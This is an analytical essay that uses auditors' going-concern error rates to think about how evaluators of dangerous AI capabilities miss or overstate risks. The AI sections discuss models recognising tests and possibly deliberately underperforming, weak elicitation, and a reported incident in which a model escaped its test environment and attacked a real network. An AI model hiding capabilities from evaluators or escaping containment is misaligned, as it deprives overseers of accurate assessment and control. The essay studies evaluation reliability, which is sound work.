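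ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, replied that audit quality had improved since the contractor Carillion collapsed in 2018. It also criticised the research for neglecting the role of company directors and the government's failure to carry out audit reforms. In January 2026 the government dropped those reforms because it considered them too expensive for companies. Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026) reports that investor and business groups expect more companies to fail without adequate warning as a result.

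Bosman's Dutch data suggest that misses are also hard to count because companies close to failure often stop publishing audit reports. Of 572 bankrupt companies that had been subject to mandatory audits, only 62 filed an audit opinion in the year before bankruptcy, and 39 of those opinions contained no warning. That is a miss rate of 63%, but it covers only the few companies that filed an opinion. Bosman also divides the same 39 misses by all 137,838 audit opinions without a warning and gets an error rate of 0.03%, which is low mostly because audited companies rarely go bankrupt.

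Some auditors saw the danger, but the public didn't hear about it. Deloitte privately warned the managers of the clothing company Mexx in June 2014, more than eight months before it went bankrupt. The company published only unaudited accounts for 2013, so no audit opinion on those accounts reached the public register. Counts based on published opinions can therefore understate what auditors knew.

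### Which auditors make fewer errors

Geiger and Rama (2006) found that the largest US audit firms had fewer false alarms and fewer misses than other firms. Hardies and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Clive Lennox with the same result. A lower threshold for issuing the opinion can't by itself explain fewer errors of both kinds. The large firms may have been better at judging which clients would fail, or their clients may have been easier to judge.

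Berglund, Eshleman and Guo (2018) tried to address that second possibility by controlling more fully for clients' financial health. With these controls, larger auditors were more likely to warn distressed clients, which suggests that some earlier studies found otherwise because they compared clients whose financial health differed. The Big Four also issued fewer false alarms. But the researchers found no evidence of a difference in misses, so they confirmed only half of Geiger and Rama's result. A modest difference would be hard to detect because bankruptcies are rare.

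The Big Four's advantage may disappear among private companies. Hardies and colleagues studied 1,375 Belgian private companies that ceased to exist within a year of the date of their accounts, from 2008 to 2013. The Big Four missed failures as often as smaller firms did. Industry specialists and more experienced partners did no better than others, and men and women did equally well. Further tests suggested that differences in caution or in clients' financial health weren't hiding a difference in accuracy. The weaker threat of lawsuits in such markets may help explain these results, as may private companies' tendency to choose an auditor on price.

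In an earlier study of private Belgian companies, Carcello, Vanstraelen and Willenborg (2009) found fewer misses and more false alarms after a stricter going-concern standard took effect in 2000. This is consistent with a lower threshold for issuing warnings. Both changes were largest for companies that failed two financial and legal tests in the new standard. Whether this was an improvement depends on how one weighs the benefit of earlier warnings to creditors against the harm of unneeded warnings to companies.

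Berglund, Herrmann and Lawson (2018) found that auditors raised fewer false alarms but missed more failures at companies with more capable managers. Perhaps auditors trust these managers' rescue plans, which often work but sometimes fail.

In a laboratory study, *The Effect of Stage of Development and Financial Health on Auditor Decision Behavior*, Rosman, Seol and Biggs (1999) recorded which information experienced auditors looked up while judging cases based on real companies. Auditors who raised false alarms had gathered different information from those who judged correctly. Auditors who missed a failing company had gathered much the same information as those who caught one, so their mistake may have been in how they weighed it.

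The more accurate auditors in the study also looked at fewer items and gave a larger share of their attention to liquidity, a company's ability to find cash when it needs it. In the 2,921 first-time US opinions, auditors cited profitability in 81% and liquidity in 56%. Poor profits are probably a less direct sign of trouble within a year than poor liquidity, but auditors who didn't cite liquidity may still have considered it, since an opinion need not list everything the auditor looked at.

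### Bank auditors and a higher threshold

Bank auditors make a very different mix of errors. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* (2025) covers 4,992 bank-years from 414 publicly traded US banks between 2002 and 2023. Auditors gave no warning before 89.7% of the failures, and 65.2% of the banks they did warn about survived the next 12 months. If the reported failure rate of 3.1% is a share of bank-years, there were about 155 failures, and auditors issued about 46 warnings, of which about 16 were correct.

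The bell-curve model from the previous section can separate the auditors' skill, d, from their threshold. The false-alarm and miss rates together give a value for d. Combined with the base rate, they also give the probability of failure at which the auditors seem to start warning.

| | US public companies, 2000–2010 | US banks, 2002–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed within a year | 0.45% | 3.1% |
| Received a warning | 15.9% | 0.9% |
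| Miss rate | 40% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 0.6% |
| Implied d | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| Implied reporting threshold | 0.7% | 25% |

On these figures, the two groups of auditors are about equally good at telling failing companies from survivors. Bank auditors miss far more failures because they wait for a much higher probability before they warn. The model is crude, and bank failures differ in many ways from those of ordinary companies, so the near-identical values of d are partly luck. Still, the difference between the thresholds is too large for rounding to explain. Bank auditors are probably reluctant to warn partly because a public warning could start a bank run.

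Bank auditors with the most expertise in a particular state's banking industry had lower rates of both errors. Larger audit firms, and specialists as measured by their national client lists, had fewer misses. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* interprets these results as a sign of caution. But the larger firms didn't issue more warnings or false alarms, so by the test Hardies and colleagues use, they look more accurate rather than more cautious. Local knowledge seems to help most, perhaps because many banks lend mainly to nearby borrowers.

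### Auditors against statistical models

In US data from 1996 to 2015, going-concern opinions on their own predicted defaults about as well as a model based on financial ratios, such as debt relative to assets (Gutiérrez Caro, 2020, *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?*). Auditors might be expected to do better, because they see internal records and can question managers, while a statistical model usually has only published figures.

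That comparison is a little unfair to auditors. A model can rank thousands of companies from safest to riskiest, whereas an opinion either contains a warning or doesn't. The comparison also measures only what auditors were willing to publish. An auditor who thinks a client has a 20% chance of failing but gives no warning counts the same as one who sees no danger.

Opinions and models also pick out partly different companies, so using both works better than using either alone. When Gutiérrez Caro added opinions to a model that used ratios and stock-market data, the number of defaults it predicted rose by 4.4%, which is like going from 100 to about 104. Type II errors did not increase. In this paper the term probably means false alarms, the reverse of its usual meaning in auditing. Opinions also improved models that included credit ratings, so auditors evidently know something that ratings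 agencies and investors don't, though their published warnings add only a little information.

Auditors may also be overlooking useful public information. *#Fail* used deep learning to measure how pessimistic social media posts were about a company. Pessimism strongly predicted failure, even after accounting for market-based estimates of default risk and for investors' bets that the share price would fall. The link was strongest among non-accelerated filers, which are smaller public companies that fail more often and have less information available about them.

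### Whether these are errors at all

Many auditors would object to having their opinions judged by whether the company later fails, because a reasonable doubt counts against them whenever the company survives. Hardies and colleagues partly agree, so they write "misclassifications" instead of "errors". A company may fail because of something that happened after the auditor signed the report, or survive because the warning prompted its managers to act. Hardies and colleagues still consider failure a reasonable benchmark for comparing auditors.

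Brackley and colleagues call the going-concern paragraph "a warning not a prediction" and conclude that auditors should issue it readily. On this view, a false alarm is a minor fault, but nearly every company that fails should have had a warning, unless its directors hid information or its fortunes changed suddenly.

Auditors probably can't meet that standard without warning about too many companies that survive. With the level of skill implied by Carson's data, they would have to warn about roughly 65% of surviving companies to catch 95% of bankruptcies, and investors would learn very little from such a common warning. The standard is more reasonable for companies whose accounts already show serious trouble, such as the 19 British companies that got no warning despite making losses and owing more than they owned.

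Lennox (2017) argues that the opinion is meant to warn investors that a company's assets may appear in the accounts at far more than they would fetch if it closed, rather than to predict bankruptcy. Lennox predicts that among companies at risk of bankruptcy, auditors will warn more often where this gap is large. If Lennox is right, an auditor could reasonably warn about one company and not about another that is equally likely to fail, and anyone judging the opinions by counting bankruptcies would see the difference as inconsistency or error.

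The wording of the US rules doesn't settle the dispute. The managers' test uses the word "probable", which KPMG's 2025 handbook on going concern interprets as a high likelihood. But only about one company in six goes bankrupt within a year of a first warning. The managers' rule came in after most of the opinions in these studies, and auditors have no percentage to follow, so they may warn earlier. A company that can't pay its debts may also avoid bankruptcy if lenders agree to wait or new investors provide money. Bosman makes a similar point about Dutch companies that restructure or refinance after a warning.

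The implied threshold of 0.7% also makes it unlikely that auditors are only forecasting bankruptcy within a year. By the formula in the previous section, an auditor would choose a threshold that low only if a miss were about 140 times as bad as a false alarm. More likely, auditors are responding to a wider set of troubles, most of which don't end in a bankruptcy filing. The 98.31% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often auditors are mistaken. Comparing auditors who judge similar companies is more informative, because the mismatch between doubt and bankruptcy affects all of them.

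Some cases are hard to classify because the company's managers gave a warning that the auditor did not. Before the US retailer Sears went bankrupt, its managers disclosed in the notes to the accounts that there was substantial doubt about its future, but its auditor, Deloitte, issued a standard opinion without a warning. Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* uses Sears as an example of a case that researchers count as a miss.

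## Errors in AI capability findings and why they are harder to count

Unlike a bankruptcy, a dangerous capability doesn't show up in any public record. Anyone checking an evaluator's finding has to gather more evidence by testing the model again with better methods, learning what criminals have done with it, or running a trial with people. All of these are better at exposing misses than false alarms, so a count of evaluators' errors would probably be skewed toward misses.

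### What could show a finding wrong

The most practical way to check a capability finding is to run a stronger test later. If an evaluator reports no sign of a dangerous capability and another team then gets the same model to do the dangerous thing under the same conditions, the original finding was a miss. But if the evaluator warned of a capability and the second team can't reproduce the result, that doesn't prove the warning wrong, because the model may lack the capability or the second team may have tested it badly.

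Choosing which models to retest can distort the count further. Under AISI's early plan, for instance, evaluators would test a model by hand only if its automated results were worrying, so nobody would retest the models that passed. In the earlier worked example with equal costs, an evaluator warned about 124 of 1,000 models, and 38 of those warnings were false alarms. The evaluator also missed 114 dangerous models among the other 876. Even a perfect retest of only the 124 would reveal the 38 false alarms but none of the misses. Retesting a random tenth of the 876 would find about 11 dangerous models, enough for a rough estimate of the real miss rate.

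Observed misuse is more convincing evidence than any test, but it usually comes too late. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from a US consulting firm, describes a 2025 espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. It also describes a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when a model escaped its test environment and attacked a real network. If an evaluator had cleared the model behind such an attack, the attack would be strong evidence of a miss. A lack of known attacks is much weaker evidence and can't clear a model, because criminals may not have tried to use it, may have hidden their use, or may have run into safeguards added in response to the evaluator's warning.

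A controlled trial, in which researchers randomly give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary tools, directly measures what the model adds. But researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they use a harmless substitute, and the volunteers may be less skilled or less determined than an attacker.

Trials also need a lot of people. Suppose 10% of participants succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. Researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 in each, they would miss it about 70% of the time. A small trial that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that an earlier warning was a false alarm.

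### Limited access and time

The capabilities an evaluator can find depend on how much access the developer gives it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and permission to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples). White-box access gives a full view of the internal workings, although the model can stay on the developer's servers.

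Black-box testing easily misses rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 100 answers has a 90% chance of never seeing one. With grey-box access, the evaluator may be able to see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and use it to estimate the chance of a short answer without waiting for it to appear. This method is less useful for tasks like a cyberattack, which can take a model hours and thousands of decisions.

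Evaluators also need information about the model. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the developer has instructed it to refuse, and an evaluator who hasn't seen those instructions may not be able to tell which. An evaluator who can test only the released product has the same problem, because the product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do.

Evaluators are also often short of time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build software to help the model or rerun failed tests, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

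Repeated attempts matter because capable models often fail. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, an evaluator would see no successes 70% of the time with one attempt, 34% of the time with three, and 3% of the time with ten.

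Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce false alarms too, because evaluators could rerun surprising results and interpret them with more context. If so, better access has the same effect as a larger d in the bell-curve model. The argument is plausible, but the paper classifies types of access and doesn't measure how much each one helps. Fine-tuning can also create a false alarm if the training examples teach the model the skill the evaluator is testing for.

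### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, through better prompts, tools, memory or more computing time. Weak elicitation causes misses, and results on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the effect can be. This benchmark is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out for itself. It doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but weak elicitation also affects tests that do.

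*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, describes two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. The GPT-6 Astra figures below come from ARC Prize, and the other two come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

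| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

If this were a test of a dangerous capability with a threshold of 90%, all three models would fall below it in the standard set-up and above it in the adapted one, so the finding would depend on the set-up. The set-up also affects comparisons between models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points in the standard set-up and by 2.5 points in the adapted one.

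The amount of reasoning the evaluator allows also matters, but mainly in the weaker set-up, where GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted set-up, it scored at least 98% at every effort level from medium up. The best adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000, so a bigger budget wouldn't have made up for the missing memory.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard set-up: it wants to compare different companies' models on equal terms. But an evaluator looking for danger should use the best set-up an attacker could plausibly get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes, retained reasoning and compression, as settings in the company's programming interface. If any paying customer can switch them on, the adapted score is the relevant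 one for judging danger.

OpenAI looked for those settings because its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored surprisingly badly for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. The company had a strong reason to correct a result that made its product look weak. If a low score on a weapons test makes a model look safe, the developer has much less reason to point out that the evaluator used the wrong settings.

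Dangerous-capability tests have similar weaknesses. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that AISI's tests may slightly underestimate models whose weights anyone can download, because AISI didn't tune those models for the tests. AISI's tests also differ in how many tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, they let a model use. Its range tests, in which a model attacks a simulated network, have allowed 100 million. Its estimates of how long a cyber task models can complete used a limit of 2.5 million, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model that fails a task at the lower limit might succeed at the higher one.

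### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may hold back or behave better than it otherwise would. Charnock and colleagues note Apollo's concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have reflected its awareness of being tested. They suggest that developers share full internal test reports and transcripts, which could help outsiders tell the difference.

The earlier figure of 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra is the share of Apollo's samples that showed signs of this awareness. It isn't an error rate, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best. In the worst case, a model would deliberately fail whenever it recognised a test. If that happened 41% of the time and the model would otherwise succeed in half its attempts, an evaluator would measure a success rate of about 30% instead of 50%. The gap would be much larger if the model recognised the most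 alarming tests more often than others, which seems likely because those tests are the least like ordinary work.

This problem mostly undermines reassuring results. If a model breaks into a network during a test, the evaluator knows it can do so, even if the model recognised the test.

### How false alarms arise

Some tests are easier than the real tasks they represent. Evaluators have often used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker must find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable program. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) criticises these exercises as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing the monitoring that a real attacker faces. AISI began building its own simulated networks partly for these reasons.

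A model can do well at each part of an attack and still fail at the whole. If an attack has ten independent steps and a model completes each one 90% of the time, it will complete all ten only 35% of the time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's short exercises in network attack simulation and in finding and exploiting flaws, but it succeeded on only 39% of the firm's hard challenges. An evaluator that ran only the short exercises could have greatly overstated the model's abilities.

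A test is contaminated if the model saw its questions or answers during training, because a high score may then reflect memory. OpenAI worried that contamination had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the public exploit-building test. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, Astra scored 39.0% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months. Contamination could explain this drop, but so could harder flaws in the newer set. Giving both sets to an older model, trained before any of the flaws became public, could help separate the explanations. If it did equally well on both, the newer set would probably not be harder, and Astra's drop would suggest memorisation.

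A contaminated test produces a false alarm only if the model's real ability is below the capability threshold. OpenAI also had evidence that didn't depend on the older test, including the complete attack on a well-defended browser, so an inflated ExploitBench score wouldn't by itself make the Critical rating wrong.

Unrealistic set-ups can also make an attack too easy. AISI has acknowledged that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. An attack that a company's security staff would quickly detect and stop could succeed in such a test.

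### The Zero Energy test

Both Astra models broke through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, also tested with its safeguards off, never did.

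GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. More runs of the same test would therefore add little, and the remaining doubts are about the set-up.

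Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details but started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search.

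The result is strong evidence that the Astra models can find their own way through a hardened network once they have some access to it. It is still unclear whether they could get that access from outside or avoid being caught by a good security team. Irregular's tests give some reason to doubt that they could avoid being caught, since GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on exercises in evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The large improvement on Zero Energy may have come from skills other than stealth.

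The test provides less evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Thesis9, AISI has noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. OpenAI had rated Sol High, one level below Critical, and Sol's failures on Zero Energy are consistent with that rating but don't confirm it. If Sol succeeded when an evaluator reran it with a larger budget, the rating would start to look like a miss. The comparison between Sol and the Astra models is more reliable, provided that the configuration error helped all three equally.

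AISI thinks the Astra results support OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Irregular, however, concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This disagreement doesn't establish that Irregular missed a dangerous capability. The two evaluators used different targets and had no common definition of "hardened", so they could both be right. The next version of AISI's range will separately test attacks that start from outside and attacks that start from an existing foothold, which should settle at least part of the question.

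### What repeat tests and comparisons have measured

Some evaluators have repeated tests, but the published rates mostly measure how often models succeed, not how often evaluators err. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3 successes in 10 attempts for the earlier version and 6 in 10 for the newer one. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The newer result also doesn't show that AISI underestimated the earlier version, because the model changed between tests.

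Comparisons between evaluators can be even less informative. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show how close the results were. Two evaluators can also agree and both be wrong if their tests share a weakness.

AISI's estimates of progress are a better example of a claim that people can check. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year, and Help Net Security reports that newer models then exceeded the projections. Outsiders know that AISI underestimated the pace because it published a number and the conditions behind it.

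### Why precautionary findings are hard to score

No later test result could have proved OpenAI's August statement about Astra wrong. A precautionary finding like that is wrong only if the evidence available at the time ruled out the danger, and judging that requires knowing what the evaluator means by "rule out." One evaluator might consider a danger ruled out when its probability is 1% or less, and another when it is 20% or less. If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the first would issue a precautionary finding and the second would not, although they agree about the evidence.

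Evaluators could fix this by stating the probability that a model has the capability. If an evaluator issues 20 precautionary findings at 30% each, about six of the models should turn out to have it. If none do, or if 15 do, the evaluator probably has a calibration problem, even if each statement that it couldn't rule out the danger was defensible.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such probabilities. If q is the stated probability, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the model has the capability and q² when it doesn't. An evaluator who says 30% therefore gets a penalty of 0.49 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. For an evaluator who privately believes that the probability is p, the expected penalty is:

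p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. An evaluator that cares only about its score does best by stating what it believes. In practice it will also care about clients and lawsuits, and may report a different number for the same reasons that it might withhold a warning.

Stating probabilities would also help outsiders tell an evaluator's caution from lack of skill. If an evaluator reports a 40% chance that a model has a dangerous capability but doesn't issue a warning, readers can see that its threshold for warning is above 40%. Researchers have had to infer auditors' thresholds because going-concern opinions contain no probabilities.

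### Records that would make error rates possible

A useful record would state exactly what the evaluator expects and the date of the retest. For example, an evaluator might give a 35% chance that a named version of a model, with its safeguards off and no initial access, will get through a specified network at least once in ten attempts of 100 million tokens each. Another team could then run the test and score the prediction without arguing about what "hardened" means.

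The conditions matter because a finding can go out of date without having been wrong. If a developer gives a model better tools and it then passes a test it used to fail, the earlier finding may have been correct for the old system. Brundage and colleagues warn that conclusions about AI systems can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and having it lapse automatically when key ones no longer hold. Anyone counting errors could then separate lapsed findings from mistaken ones.

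A fixed retest date would partly serve the same purpose as the one-year limit in auditing. Without it, an evaluator's apparent accuracy would depend on how long people kept testing the model, since better prompts and tools can reveal more of the same model's capabilities over time. The choice of date would still affect the results, as it did for the Dutch going-concern opinions.

The computing cost of a retest can be small. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 12 runs on Zero Energy come to about $2,000. Access is likely to be the bigger obstacle, because developers replace models and may stop offering the old ones. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to a model version after it has been replaced, so that others can repeat their work. They also point out that a model may change during the 20 business days before release, in which case the evaluator may have tested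 a version quite different from the one the public gets.

Someone would also have to collect and publish the records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of auditors' quality. These assessments would need to include unpublished findings, because evaluators could otherwise appear more accurate by keeping doubtful findings private.

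Even with perfect records, evaluators would need a while to measure their error rates precisely. If they miss about half of dangerous models, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 models known to be dangerous. Carson and colleagues used 396 bankruptcies to estimate how often auditors miss, while only a few developers release models anywhere near the highest thresholds. Evaluators could build a track record faster by scoring many narrower predictions, such as whether a model will solve each of 50 tasks. But predictions about the same model tend to be wrong together, so 100 of them would provide less information than one prediction about each of 100 models.

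## How the threat of lawsuits changes what auditors report

When a company fails and its auditor gave no warning, investors and lenders who lost money often sue the auditor, which may be one of the few parties that can still pay. The Journal of Accountancy describes one argument they can make, known as "deepening insolvency", which holds that the company borrowed more, survived longer and lost more of other people's money because the auditor didn't warn. If an auditor warns about a company that then survives, the client could sue, but investors have little to sue over. Lawsuits therefore mainly raise the cost of a missed warning, which should lower the threshold for reporting.

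### Who can sue an auditor

Investors usually sue US auditors under federal securities law, where the main type of claim requires proof that the auditor intended to deceive. State law also allows suits for ordinary negligence, meaning careless work. A client can sue its own auditor for negligence because the two have a contract, but states disagree about when a lender or other outsider can.

Under the narrowest rule, which comes from the 1931 New York case *Ultramares v. Touche*, an outsider can sue an auditor for negligence only if their relationship is almost as close as a contract. An audit firm had certified the accounts of an insolvent rubber importer, and a finance company relied on them when it lent the importer money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that the lender could not recover for negligence alone. Otherwise, he wrote, auditors would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for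 an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

The Restatement rule, named after an influential summary of American law, also protects a limited group of people if the auditor knows that the client intends to show them the report. The broader foreseeability rule protects anyone the auditor could reasonably have expected to rely on the report. The supreme courts of New Jersey and Wisconsin adopted it in 1983.

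Suppose a furniture maker tells its auditor that it needs audited accounts to get a bank loan. It borrows from a bank the auditor has never dealt with, and a timber supplier reads the same accounts and sells to it on credit. If the furniture maker fails and the audit was careless, probably neither the bank nor the supplier could sue the auditor under *Ultramares*. The bank could sue under the Restatement rule, and both probably could under the foreseeability rule.

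States also differ in how they divide damages. If a court finds an auditor 20% responsible for a $50 million loss and the other responsible parties are bankrupt, the auditor may have to pay the whole $50 million under joint and several liability, but only $10 million under proportionate liability. The difference matters a great deal in going-concern cases because the client has usually run out of money.

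Who can sue an auditor also remains an open question outside the United States. In *Auditors face liability risk in longer going concern reviews*, Healey and Smith (2026) write that UK auditors are receiving more requests to extend the period a going-concern review covers. The two lawyers warn that agreeing could in some circumstances make an auditor liable to third parties.

### Evidence from state law

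*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) provides the best evidence that liability affects warnings. It compared financially distressed companies across states, accounting for both who could sue auditors for negligence and how courts divided the damages. Auditors were more likely to warn about companies in high-liability states.

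States differ in many other ways, so that comparison alone can't show that liability was the cause. The researchers therefore also studied two sudden cuts in liability. In 1992 California's supreme court replaced a broad negligence rule with the Restatement rule, and in 1995 New Jersey's legislature restricted outsiders' claims by statute. After these changes, auditors became significantly less likely to warn about companies in the two states relative to companies elsewhere.

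This method, known as difference-in-differences, uses the other states to estimate what would have happened without the legal change. If warnings fell from 20% to 14% in California and from 20% to 18% elsewhere, for instance, the estimated effect would be a drop of four percentage points, not six. The method works only if warnings would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. California's economy was weak in the early 1990s, but that should have led to more warnings, not fewer. New Jersey's statute came in the same year as a federal reform that also reduced auditors' liability, but that reform applied in the comparison states too. The biggest weakness is probably that only two states changed their rules, so an unrelated local event could have distorted the result.

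Gaver, Paterson and Pacini, in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, looked for a similar effect among insurers, using 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004 of loss reserves, the money insurers set aside for claims. They report that state liability standards affected auditors' behaviour, which suggests the effect isn't limited to going-concern opinions.

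Blay, Moon and Paterson (2016), in *There's No Place Like Home*, found some contrary evidence. They studied first-time warnings by smaller US audit firms from 2002 to 2011 and found no significant link between warnings and whether a state made it easier for outsiders to sue auditors. Their measure only divided states into high and low liability, so it may have been too crude to detect a modest effect. It also compared different states, which is weaker evidence than the change in warnings after California and New Jersey cut liability.

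### Evidence from federal judges

*Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* uses the make-up of federal appeals courts to measure litigation risk. In each regional court, three randomly chosen judges hear a case. Earlier research had found that companies in regions with more judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more likely to face investor lawsuits, and that these suits were less likely to be dismissed and led to larger settlements.

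The measure of risk is the probability that Democratic appointees form a majority on a randomly chosen panel. On a court with 12 judges, that probability is 24% if four are Democratic appointees and 50% if six are.

The sample contains 17,073 company-years of financially distressed US companies from 2001 to 2014. Among clients of audit firms outside the Big Four, an 18-percentage-point increase in the measure (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a first-time warning by 0.88 percentage points, from a base of 10%. The Big Four did not change their behaviour significantly. The analysis controlled for factors including companies' size, debts, cash flow and share-price volatility, and the local unemployment rate and presidential vote. The result for smaller audit firms also held when the researchers compared each company with itself in other years.

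The paper's model could explain the difference between large and small firms. It treats the cost of a miss as the chance of a lawsuit times the amount the auditor would lose in one. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a lawsuit costs 20. If the chance of a lawsuit after a miss rises from 5% to 25%, the reporting threshold falls from 50% to 17%. If the chance rises from 50% to 70%, the threshold falls only from 9% to 7%. Investors already have good reason to sue the Big Four, which can afford large settlements, so judges who are friendlier to investors may add little to those firms' risk.

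### The 1995 federal reform

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 made class-action lawsuits against auditors harder to win and introduced proportionate liability. *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) compared auditors' reports before and after the Act. The miss rate, meaning the share of bankrupt companies that had received no going-concern warning, rose from 41% to 55%.

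Geiger (2001), in *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation*, a summary for practising accountants, describes a sample of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. The analysis controlled for company size, financial stress, loan defaults, and how long the audit report and the bankruptcy filing took. The drop in warnings occurred among companies with low financial stress, where auditors had more room for judgment. A change in threshold should have the most effect on these companies, since an auditor would probably warn about a company in desperate trouble under either set of rules.

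The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of how much auditors' incentives would have had to change. If their skill stayed at the level implied by Carson and colleagues' data, a rise in the miss rate from 41% to 55% would mean a miss had become about a third less costly relative to a false alarm. That change is large but plausible for a law that protected auditors from paying other people's share of the damages.

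Geiger and Raghunandan had no comparison group that escaped the reform, so something else that changed in the late 1990s could explain part of the drop. One obvious candidate is that the same law turned the auditor's duty to evaluate going-concern problems into a federal legal requirement, but that should have encouraged warnings.

Rickling, Bitter and West (2020), in *Going-Concern Decisions and the Global Financial Crisis*, summarise two other studies of the reform. One found that both large and small audit firms warned less afterwards, and that the change was bigger among the largest six. The other found a change only among the largest six. Proportionate liability may explain why the largest firms changed more, because joint and several liability is most dangerous for the defendant with the most money.

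### Enron and the years after

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed soon afterwards. The share of bankrupt US companies whose auditors had given a prior warning then rose from about 40% to about 70%. *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2005) also found that auditors became more likely to warn after December 2001, based on 226 financially stressed companies that entered bankruptcy from 2000 to 2003. In the bell-curve model, if auditors' skill did not change, a rise from 40% to 70% would mean that a miss had become about 2.7 times as costly relative to a false alarm.

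The increase in warnings after Enron didn't last. In *Going concern modifications, CPA firm size, and the Enron effect*, Nogler (2008) examined 1,204 public companies that filed for bankruptcy from 1997 to 2005. According to Rickling and colleagues, Nogler found that the effect weakened over the four years after Enron. In *Auditor Conservatism after Enron*, Read and Feldmann (2010) followed auditors for longer and found that the effect lasted through 2005, but warnings were back to their earlier level in 2006 and 2007.

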